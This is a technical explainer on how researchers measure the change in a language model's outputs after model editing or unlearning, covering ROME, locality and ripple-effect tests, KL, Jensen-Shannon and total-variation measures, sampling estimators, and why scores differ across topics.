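# Measuring how far editing or unlearning moves a model's outputs, and comparing the measurements across topics

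## What editing and unlearning change, and what a measurement compares

Model editing and unlearning both change a language model after training. Editing makes a small change meant to alter particular facts or answers. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data, or the model's knowledge of a chosen subject. Both exist because retraining a large model from scratch whenever a fact goes out of date or someone asks a company to delete their data costs too much. Both also tend to change answers that nobody meant to change, so researchers compare the changed model with a reference model on the same prompts. The output displacement is the amount by which the two sets of outputs differ.

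### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes in "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

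A model answers questions in the same way. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" is part of the text. Many tests of edited models instead compare the probabilities of possible answers, without letting the model write. Jurafsky and Martin use this method to judge the tone of a sentence, comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the same prompt and taking the higher.

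The rule for picking a token is separate from the model. A greedy program always takes the most likely token, while a sampling program draws at random according to the probabilities. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, shows "The city of Paris is" continuing with "the capital of France" under the greedy rule and with "accordion Tuesday gravel" under unrestricted sampling. Two models with identical distributions can therefore write different sentences. Conversely, if an edit lowers the probability of "Illinois" from 0.9 to 0.5 and it remains the most likely token, the greedy answer stays the same even though the distribution has changed substantially.

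### What an edit does

In an example from *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers that Watts Humphrey works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, and an edit should change that answer to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Humphrey's colleague Mike also works at the Illinois institute, and the model's answer about him should stay the same.

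*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways of making such a change into three groups. The first trains the model further on the new fact, with a limit on how far its weights may move. The second uses another network to predict the right change to the weights. The third, locate-then-edit, looks for the place where the model stores the fact and alters only the weights there.

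Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, an early locate-then-edit method, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where to edit, they ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run gave "Seattle". In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so the model usually no longer gave that answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovered, that state mattered for the fact. Over 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise cut the probability of the predicted answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position ran through the feed-forward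 parts of the middle layers, which process each token position separately.

ROME treats a weight matrix in one of those layers as a lookup table. The name "Watts Humphrey" produces a vector, called the key. The matrix turns the key into another vector, called the value, from which later layers derive the employer. ROME searches for a value that makes the model output "MIT", then changes the matrix so that Humphrey's key returns the new value and other keys return nearly what they did before. Meng and colleagues describe the result on their project page as a small change to a small set of weights.

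Later methods spread the change over several layers and install thousands of facts at once. Liu and colleagues write the objective that many of them share as

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_i \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_j \lVert \Delta k_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix and $\Delta$ is the change to it. The $k_i$ are the keys of the facts to edit, the $m_i$ are the values that would produce the new answers, and the $k_j$ are keys for a sample of other facts. The first sum shrinks as the edited matrix's outputs for the $k_i$ get closer to the $m_i$. The second shrinks as the change has less effect on the other facts, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, so a larger $\lambda$ favors edits that disturb those facts less. The formula does not guarantee Mike's answer, because if the keys for Mike and Humphrey are similar, the same $\Delta$ changes the outputs for both.

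Meng and colleagues observed this kind of spillover when they edited GPT-2 XL to place Pierre Curie's work in medicine instead of physics. After edits with two older methods that use a second network, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. After a ROME edit, it placed Millikan in astronomy, as it had before editing. Astronomy is also wrong, but a stability test rightly counts this as a pass because the edit did not change the answer.

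Some edits do far more harm. Yang and colleagues used ROME to insert the single fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, which then stopped producing coherent text. The models they tested were small and are now old, so this case doesn't show how often current methods fail this badly.

### What unlearning does

Unlearning doesn't have to replace what it removes. In the strict sense, it divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the rest. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard aim, which is that the changed model should behave like a retrained model, one trained from the start on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean only this.

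Suppose the forget set holds every document that names Humphrey's employer. A model retrained without those documents might still guess where he works, perhaps correctly, from clues in the remaining documents. Yoon and colleagues point out that retrained models can still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses every question about the forget set may be further from the retrained model than one that answers some of them.

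Much of the research uses "unlearning" more loosely. Yoon and colleagues find that researchers apply the term to methods that lower the probability of certain outputs, scramble internal representations, overwrite answers, train the model to refuse, or put filters around a model without changing its weights. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, defines unlearning by the model's outputs. They should deviate substantially from the undesirable answer on forget prompts and rewordings of them, and stay close to the desired answer on retain prompts. Under this definition, the forget set consists of prompts paired with answers, whereas the strict definition uses training documents.

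Under the output definition, unlearning succeeds when the model's outputs on forget prompts move far from the original model's. The strict definition instead requires a small displacement from the retrained model on all prompts, regardless of the distance from the original.

### Three choices behind every measurement

Every measurement of displacement depends on a choice of outputs, a choice of reference and a choice of prompts.

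The outputs can be probabilities, chosen answers or written text. Probabilities are the most sensitive, because a formula such as KL divergence turns two next-token distributions into one number that reflects even shifts that don't change the text a reader sees. Tests of chosen answers are coarser, and Liu and colleagues show how they can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. One common test checks whether the model produces an exact string, so "MIT" fails if the required string is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Another compares the probabilities of two candidates. Mike's answer passes as long as the Illinois institute remains more probable than MIT, even if a third university has become more probable than either. Written text is what users see, but it varies with the rule for picking tokens, and someone has to judge whether two differently worded passages agree.

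The reference can be the original model or a retrained one, but many tests use no reference model and compare the edited model's outputs with an answer key. That works badly when the original model never gave the answers in the key. Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common test set for editing. A second model judged that only about 33 per cent of the replies agreed with the key, and the exact-string test accepted only about 0.5 per cent of those. A low score after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the edit. Comparing with the original model removes this problem, but it treats that model's errors, such as calling Millikan an astronomer, as outputs to preserve.

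The choice of prompts also affects the measurement. Researchers usually test the target fact in several wordings, then ask some questions whose answers should not change. Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which an edit leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged, and the result depends heavily on which unrelated prompts are used. After ordinary further training on new facts, GPT-2 XL scored 23.2 per cent on the unrelated questions in ZsRE, down from 24.2, which suggests almost no damage. Meng and colleagues then built CounterFact, a test set that includes questions about subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. On those questions, the same kind of training cut the pass rate from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent. The two falls can't be compared directly because the tests score answers differently. But Meng and colleagues attribute the nearly unchanged ZsRE score to its prompts,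 which cover such a wide range of facts that few are closely related to the edited one.

A locality test on a handful of prompts can also fail to detect a general collapse. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that reassigned Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edit passed the locality test, yet the model then scored 54.6 per cent on two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, where guessing gives 50. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, failed the locality test, but the model scored 70.8 per cent on the same questions. Two cases don't establish how often this happens, but they show that an edit that passes a locality test on a few prompts can damage the model more than one that fails it.

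The same choice matters more in unlearning studies, because the prompts help define the task. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retain set in effect determines what the model should forget. If it includes Humphrey's publications, the request is to forget his employer. If it leaves them out, a method can erase everything about him and still score well. *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) deals with this by using separate test sets for the facts to remove, unseen rewordings of the questions about those facts, other facts about the same person, and other people. It reports a score for each, so readers can see damage to one group even when results on another are good.

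### Wanted, unwanted and disputed changes

Only some of the changes in the university example are easy to classify. Liu and colleagues take the film question below from a test set; the last three rows extend their example.

| Question | Original answer | Answer after the edit | Status of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Watts Humphrey work? | Illinois Institute of Technology | MIT | Wanted |
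| Where does Mike work? | Illinois Institute of Technology | MIT | Unwanted |
| Who played Desmond Doss's father in *Hacksaw Ridge*? | Hugo Weaving | Another actor | Unwanted |
| In which city does Humphrey work? | Chicago | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Wanted, as a consequence |
| Do Humphrey and Mike have the same employer? | Yes | No | Wanted, as a consequence |
| In which city does Humphrey live? | Chicago | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Disputed |

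*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) argues that an edit should also change the facts that follow from it. A ripple effect is the spread of a change from the edited subject to related ones. After an edit that moves Lionel Messi to Inter Miami, for example, a model should no longer place him in the French league. The paper's test set, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and has six criteria. Four check that a change spreads to facts that follow logically, to two kinds of question that chain the new fact with another, and to other names for the same subject. The other two check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, so giving someone a new brother should not displace an existing sister or change the answer about their mother. Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models and found that the methods could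 install the fact itself but often failed to change the facts that follow from it.

Later work keeps the distinction. *ChainEdit* (2025) separates beneficial ripple effects from harmful ones, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still scores edits on the six criteria. The scores in the 2026 paper cover only edits that pass an initial check, so two methods may be scored on different sets of edits. For that reason, the paper draws no strong conclusions about related knowledge.

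It is harder to say whether Humphrey's home should change, because a new employer in another state makes a move likely but not certain. Cohen and colleagues list Messi's country of residence among the facts that a transfer might affect, and a test built on that pattern would count a new home city for Humphrey as correct. A test that classes his home among "other facts about the same person" would count the same answer as damage. Unlearning raises a similar dispute. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. The answer depends on what the person making the request wants, which no formula can determine.

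A content-agnostic measure of displacement registers how much the outputs changed, but not which answers changed or whether they improved. It can give the same score to Mike's false move to MIT and to the correct change in the city where Humphrey works. This may be a defect, or it may be a sensible way to keep disputes about content out of the measurement.

The same measured change in outputs may not mean the same thing on every topic. A model might start out almost certain of Humphrey's employer, divide its probability among many candidates for Mike's, and decline to answer a question about making a weapon. If its outputs then moved equally far on all three, the model could be giving a different answer to the first question, redistributing probability among its guesses on the second, and no longer refusing the third.

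## The formulas: how two sets of outputs become one number

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Louvre in Lyon, then checks for spillover with the prompt "The capital of France is". To keep the arithmetic short, assume the model has only three possible next tokens. Two edits change their probabilities as follows.

| Next token | Original | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
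| Paris | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

When the answer starts with "the", all three models complete it as "the city of Paris", which is correct. Edit A made a false answer nine times as likely, while edit B mostly changed the wording. Someone checking for damage would want to reject edit A and probably accept edit B.

### Comparing two next-token distributions

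Write $P$ for the original model's distribution and $Q$ for the changed model's. The KL divergence from one to the other is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

For each token $x$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the edited model's, and weights it by the original probability. Under edit A, "Paris" contributes 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) = 0.529, "Lyon" contributes 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.45) = −0.110, and "the" contributes nothing because its probability did not change. The total is 0.419 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Under edit B, "the" contributes −0.110 and "Lyon" contributes nothing, so the total is the same.

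Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the reverse KL, which uses the changed model's probabilities as weights. It is 0.695 nats for both edits, larger than the forward KL because each edited model puts 0.45 on a token to which the original gave 0.05.

The two directions can differ by much more than this. A third edit might give "Paris" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The most likely answer is still "Paris", but $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is infinite, because the edited model gives zero probability to tokens that the original could produce. The reverse KL is only 0.105. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) gives the general result that cutting a distribution down to its $k$ most likely entries makes the KL infinite in one direction and leaves it finite in the other. A model's raw probabilities are never exactly zero, but filters and numerical rounding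 can make them so.

Editing research mostly uses $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, with the original model first. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines locality as the average of this KL over randomly chosen unrelated prompts, and Liu and colleagues use the same direction. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward, usually puts the trained model first. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), for example, starts from an objective that penalizes this reverse KL from a reference model. A reported KL value is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the direction.

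The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.121 nats for edits A and B, and 0.036 for the edit that made the model certain of Paris. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, which it reaches when the two distributions have no token in common.

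Total variation distance is the easiest of these measures to read:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)| .$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that moved, which is 0.40 under both edits. It measures absolute rather than relative change. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore adds about as much to the distance as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first change could make a model that almost never gives a dangerous answer sometimes give one.

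### Scores based on ranks and answers

Some measures use only the ranking of the tokens. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models have the same most likely token. "Paris" remains the most likely token under both edits, so top-1 agreement does not detect either edit.

Top-k overlap extends the comparison to the $k$ most likely tokens. With $S_k(P)$ and $S_k(Q)$ for the two sets of tokens,

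$$\mathrm{overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k(P)\cap S_k(Q)|}{k} .$$

Liu and colleagues favor this measure because it gives a percentage and because the choice of $k$ makes the test stricter or looser. They note that it ignores the sizes of the probabilities and the order of tokens within the set. This can produce perverse results. "Lyon" and "the" tie for second place in the original model, but suppose their probabilities were 0.06 and 0.04 instead. With $k=2$, edit A would then get a perfect overlap of 1, since "Paris" and "Lyon" are still the top two. Edit B would get 0.5 because it brings "the" into the top two.

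The older scores rely on an answer key. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the two formulas that came with CounterFact for the preference test, which compares the old answer with the edited one. The Neighborhood Score is the share of prompts on which $Q(\text{old})>Q(\text{new})$. The Neighborhood Magnitude is the difference $Q(\text{old})-Q(\text{new})$. Here the old answer is "Paris" and the new one is "Lyon". Both edits pass the preference test, with edit A giving "Paris" 0.50 and "Lyon" 0.45.

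The magnitude is 0.05 for edit A and 0.45 for edit B, so it does separate them. But like the preference test, it leaves out any third answer. If edit A had raised "Marseille" instead, both edits would score 0.45. In a real example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. Mentioning the Louvre then also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which neither measure includes, so they added a third measure, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ on the same prompts, which covers every token.

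Researchers use teacher-forced accuracy as well as the exact-string test to check whether the model still gives the reference answer. They feed the model the question and the reference answer, then count how many of the answer's tokens the model ranks first at their positions. Once the model has read "Massachusetts", it will probably rank "Institute of Technology" highly whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues measured how much this inflates the score. On ZsRE, the unedited Llama-3 model scored 37.6 per cent on questions where its replies disagreed with the answer key and 40.6 per cent where they agreed. The preference test had a similar problem. On a version of CounterFact, the same model passed 81.2 per cent of the questions where its replies disagreed with the key.

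| Measure | Range | Edit A | Edit B | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(original‖edited) | 0 to infinity | 0.419 | 0.419 | Which tokens changed; gives little weight to tokens the original rarely used |
| KL(edited‖original) | 0 to infinity | 0.695 | 0.695 | Which tokens changed; gives little weight to tokens the edited model rarely uses |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | 0.121 | 0.121 | Which tokens changed; further change once no tokens are shared |
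| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Which tokens changed; proportional change in rare tokens |
| Top-1 agreement | 0 or 1 per prompt | 1 | 1 | Everything below first place |
| Top-k overlap | 0 to 1 | Depends on tie | Depends on tie | Probabilities, and order within the top k |
| Old answer preferred to edited one | Pass or fail | Pass | Pass | All other tokens, and the margin |
| Neighborhood Magnitude | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | All other tokens |

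These measures constrain one another, which helps in checking published numbers. KL divergence is always at least twice the square of the total variation (in the example, KL is 0.419 and the minimum is 0.32). On prompts that repeat the edited statement before asking the question, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report an average Neighborhood Magnitude of 0.08 for the unedited GPT-2 XL and −0.38 after ROME edits. A fall that large requires an average total variation of at least 0.23, and therefore an average KL of at least 0.1 nats. They report an average KL of 0.000033, which doesn't fit the formula as printed. Their code may have divided the sum by the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, 50,257 tokens, in which case the true average would be about 1.7 nats. Their ranking of methods on a given model would then still be valid, but their KL values couldn't be compared with those in other papers.

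### Why a divergence can't tell an error from a rephrasing

KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation must give the two edits identical scores, because each formula adds up terms that depend only on a token's two probabilities, so the tokens' names don't affect the total. Swapping the names "Lyon" and "the" throughout the table of probabilities turns the column for edit A into the column for edit B. The original column stays the same because both tokens had a probability of 0.05, so the two edits produce the same terms.

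Mathematicians call this property invariance under relabelling. It holds for every measure that uses only the paired probabilities, so choosing a different divergence or computing it more precisely won't separate edits A and B. A measure that separates them has to include some information about what the tokens mean. The Neighborhood Magnitude includes a little, because someone chose which two answers it compares.

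### Distances that use meaning

There are three common ways to put more of that information in.

Optimal transport treats the change as a moving job. Someone first sets a cost $c(x,y)$ for moving a unit of probability from token $x$ to token $y$, low for tokens with similar meanings and high for the rest. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y),$$

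where $\gamma(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$. Let the cost be 0.1 between "Paris" and "the", and 1 between either of them and "Lyon". Both edits take 0.40 away from "Paris". Edit A moves it to "Lyon" at a cost of 0.40, and edit B moves it to "the" at a cost of 0.04. If every pair of different tokens cost 1, the distance would reduce to total variation and the two edits would again be equal.

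Kernel distances use a table of similarities $k(x,y)$ instead of costs:

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_{x,y}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\,k(x,y)\,\big(P(y)-Q(y)\big).$$

If each token has a similarity of 1 to itself, "Paris" and "the" have a similarity of 0.9, and "Lyon" has a similarity of 0 to both, the squared distance is 0.32 for edit A and 0.032 for edit B.

Grouping is a simpler method that merges answers with the same meaning and then applies an ordinary divergence to the groups. With "Paris" and "the" merged, the original model gives a probability of 0.95 to the correct group and 0.05 to "Lyon". Edit B changes neither probability, so its KL divergence is zero. Edit A changes them to 0.55 and 0.45, so its KL divergence is 0.409.

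All of these give the result that a person checking for damage would want, but only because the example came with convenient costs, similarities and groups. On a real model, someone has to supply them. A token such as "the" has no fixed meaning, since it could also begin "the city of Lyon", so it usually makes more sense to compare whole answers. That requires sampling and, for grouping, a judge to decide which answers are equivalent. Vocabulary size is also an obstacle to comparing tokens. Zhang and Ba put the vocabularies of current models at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so a full transport calculation would need a table of about 17 billion costs for even the smallest. Kernel distances can avoid such a table if the similarities come from embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, because the calculation then reduces to the distance between two average vectors.

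But embeddings have their own errors. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested them on sets of three texts: a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. An embedding passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Embeddings from ordinary and instruction-trained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models failed on some sets at every layer, though less often in the later layers. Models trained specifically to produce embeddings were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name, but much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a color, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. A distance built on these embeddings should therefore distinguish Paris from Lyon well, but be less reliable at distinguishing "Humphrey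 hired Mike" from "Mike hired Humphrey".

Measures that use meaning also depend on the choice of embedding model or judge, so two laboratories may get different numbers from the same outputs. With a plain divergence such as total variation, they will get the same number if they start from the same probabilities.

### From one token to a whole answer

So far every formula has covered a single next token, but most answers are longer. The KL divergence between two models' whole answers has the same form as before, with the sum now running over every possible text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, also give it in a step-by-step form, which follows from the chain rule of probability:

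$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{s}P(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $s$ ranges over every possible beginning of an answer, including the empty one, and $P(s)$ is the probability that the original model's answer starts with $s$. For each $s$, the formula measures how much the two next-token distributions differ and weights the result by $P(s)$.

The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose that edit B also disturbed what comes after "the", by 2 nats in either direction, so that the model now often writes "the city of Lyon". The original model starts with "the" only 5 per cent of the time, so this adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 to $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, for a total of 0.519. The edited model starts with "the" 45 per cent of the time, so the reverse KL rises by 0.90, from 0.695 to 1.595. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, the direction that editing researchers favor, therefore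 gives little weight to mistakes in text that only the edited model is likely to write. This is a good reason to report the reverse KL as well when new falsehoods in long answers are a concern.

Comparing whole answers doesn't remove the relabelling problem either. "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are different strings, so the formula counts them as unrelated outcomes unless someone groups them.

Nobody can compute the full sum for a modern model. With 130,000 tokens there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible texts of just five tokens, and in principle answers can be of any length. Mitchell and colleagues ran into this when they developed MEND, a method that trains a second network to make edits and uses KL divergence to keep those edits local. For a fact-checking task with two possible outputs, they could compute the exact value. For question answering, they took the reference answer from the dataset,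 $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and averaged the next-token divergence along it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

The prompt is $x$, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. For example, one of the unrelated questions is which fictional work the character Dennis Rickman belongs to, and the calculation runs along the tokens of the answer, "EastEnders". For ordinary prose, it runs along the tokens of a passage of text.

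This takes little compute and gives the same number every time, but it covers only one of the possible answers. If neither model would have written the reference answer, the average describes situations that don't arise in use. Long reference answers can also lower the average. For example, if the models differ by 0.419 nats on the first token of a five-token answer and agree on the other four because the first token makes the rest obvious, the average is 0.084 nats.

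Liu and colleagues avoid this by measuring only at the last token of the question, where the model is about to start its answer. This misses any change later in the answer. An edit that left the first token unchanged but turned "the city of Paris" into "the city of Lyon" would get a perfect score. They acknowledge the general limitation and defend the choice as a practical compromise.

### Estimating the divergence by sampling

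Instead of using a fixed text, researchers can let a model write its own. To estimate $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, they draw answers from the original model, compute $\ln(P/Q)$ for each, and take the average. This plain estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but individual draws can be far off. For edit A, counting only the first token, a draw of "Paris" gives 0.588, "the" gives 0 and "Lyon" gives −2.197. Over many draws the average approaches the correct value of 0.419, but one draw in twenty is negative, which a KL divergence can never be.

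In 2020, John Schulman proposed a popular correction that adds $Q/P-1$ to each draw. That term averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased in theory. With the term added, no draw can be negative. In the example, "Paris" now gives 0.143, but "Lyon", a rare draw that was negative before the correction, gives 5.803, about fourteen times the true value.

Amini and colleagues recommend a different remedy, Rao-Blackwellization. It samples a text as usual, but computes the exact divergence between the two complete next-token distributions at every step and adds up the results. In the one-token example, this gives exactly 0.419 every time. With longer texts, the result still varies from sample to sample, but only because the preceding tokens differ. The calculation at each step is the same as in Mitchell's method, but the text comes from the model instead of a dataset, and the steps are summed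 instead of averaged.

To compare the estimators, Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones. They used 512 short openings and drew 4,000 continuations of each from the newly trained model, so they were estimating a reverse KL in the sense used here. The plain estimator and the Rao-Blackwellized one both averaged 6.76 nats. With one continuation per opening, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 0.11 for the Rao-Blackwellized one. With ten, it was 0.05 and 0.03. Schulman's version averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54 for single continuations, and the paper attributes the low average to numerical instability. Amini and colleagues also prove that their estimator is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than the plain one's, so its main advantage doesn't depend on this experiment with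 a small, old model. The experiment doesn't test how much the estimator helps on a larger model after a small edit.

The 6.76 nats is a total for a whole review, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.419 for a single token. Totals grow with length, so papers that sum over tokens will report much larger numbers than papers that average over them.

Most of the work on these estimators comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers need both the value of the divergence and its gradient, which they use to adjust the model's weights. Zhang and Ba point out that an estimator can get one right and the other wrong. The plain estimator and Schulman's give correct values but wrong gradients, which doesn't matter for someone who only wants to measure an edit. A third common choice, half the square of the log ratio, gives correct gradients but wrong values. On edit A it averages 0.276 instead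 of 0.419, so anyone who borrows measuring code from a training library should check which estimator it uses.

### Leaving out the unlikely tokens

Computing exact next-token divergences requires the full distribution from both models at every step. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 130,000, that is 65 million probabilities per model. Because a few tokens usually have most of the probability, many researchers keep only the $k$ most likely tokens and drop the rest.

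Cutting off the sum can make the divergence too high or too low. With $k=1$, edit A's divergence becomes 0.529, the contribution of "Paris" alone, which is too high. If an edit instead raised "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.99, the truncated sum would be −0.086. It is safer to combine all the dropped tokens into a single "other" outcome. The resulting divergence is 0.368 for edit A, and it can never be negative or exceed the true value.

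Zhang and Ba remove the bias by drawing one of the dropped tokens at random and weighting its log ratio by the combined probability of all the dropped tokens. In the example, that combined probability is 0.10, and the draw is equally likely to be "Lyon" or "the". The estimate is therefore either 0.309 or 0.529, and the average is 0.419. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) uses a similar combination of exact and sampled terms to train tools that translate a model's internal states into next-token distributions. The combination did better than plain truncation in the early layers and on average across the network, but worse at the final layer.

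The sampled token adds noise and isn't always worth including. When Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, the average score was 42.2 per cent when they kept 32 tokens and dropped the rest, and 42.3 per cent when they also included the sampled token. But these scores measure the trained model's answers, and a bias too small to affect training could still matter when the divergence itself is the result.

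Truncation may not save any time. *JuDi* (2026), which uses KL divergence to speed up text generation, found that the calculation over the full vocabulary ran 1.8 times faster than the fastest truncated one, because finding the top $k$ tokens took longer than adding up all the terms. Researchers who can run both models side by side and discard the probabilities as they go therefore have little reason to truncate. Those who need to store the distributions for later comparison still have to choose between a biased estimate and a noisier one.

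## Why one measure gives different numbers on different topics

The KL divergence on a topic depends on both what the edit did and the model's confidence before the edit. Top-1 agreement also depends on starting confidence, but it can rank two topics in the opposite order from KL divergence.

### The effect of starting confidence

A language model gives every token a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' scores is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. An edit changes the probabilities by changing these scores, so the change in log-odds is a reasonable measure of the edit's strength.

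Take a question with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the original probability of the first. If an edit changes the log-odds by $d$, the new probability is $q=pe^{d}/(1-p+pe^{d})$. Putting this into the KL formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\!\big(1-p+pe^{d}\big)-pd\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{2}.$$

The approximation holds for small $d$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the model is evenly divided, and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. With $d=-1$, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.27, and the exact KL is 0.120 nats. With the same $d$, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.97, and the KL is 0.007 nats. The first KL is 17 times the second, although $d$ is the same.

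The result extends to a full vocabulary. If $\delta_x$ is the change in the score of token $x$, then for small changes the KL is about half the variance of $\delta_x$, weighted by the original probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have almost no weight, so even a large reordering of them adds little to the KL.

The pattern reverses when we compare changed answers instead of equal pushes, and KL is then larger where the model started out more confident. If the first answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the KL is 4.50 nats. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the KL is 0.081 nats. The most likely answer changes in both cases, so top-1 agreement counts them equally. But top-1 agreement makes topics on which the model is unsure look fragile, because a push of $d=-1$ is enough to change the answer when the model starts at 0.6 and far too small when it starts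 at 0.99.

Results from Liu and colleagues fit this account. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in one run and 2,000 ZsRE edits in another. At one setting, both runs disturbed the internal representations of a sample of other facts by the same amount, to the printed precision, in all five edited layers. But on the unrelated test prompts, the average KL was 0.127 for CounterFact and 0.448 for ZsRE, and top-1 agreement was 86.5 and 56.0 per cent, respectively. The runs used different edits and test prompts, so starting confidence is only one possible cause of the gap.

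The two measures can also rank runs differently. When Liu and colleagues put much less weight on protecting other facts in the CounterFact run, its KL rose to 0.552 and its top-1 agreement fell to 74.1 per cent. That KL is higher than the ZsRE run's 0.448, even though the ZsRE run moved the model much further by top-1 agreement. This would happen if the model's top candidates for the first token were closer in probability on ZsRE, where small shifts can change which token leads, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

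### Topics the model knows, guesses at or declines

Entropy, $-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is zero when the model is certain. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) reports the average next-token entropy of four models, before any unlearning, on questions from MMLU, which covers general academic subjects, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security.

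| Model | MMLU | WMDP | MMLU ÷ WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 3.374 | 1.963 | 1.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.556 | 4.434 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.107 | 3.645 | 1.13 |
| Yi-34B | 1.889 | 1.841 | 1.03 |

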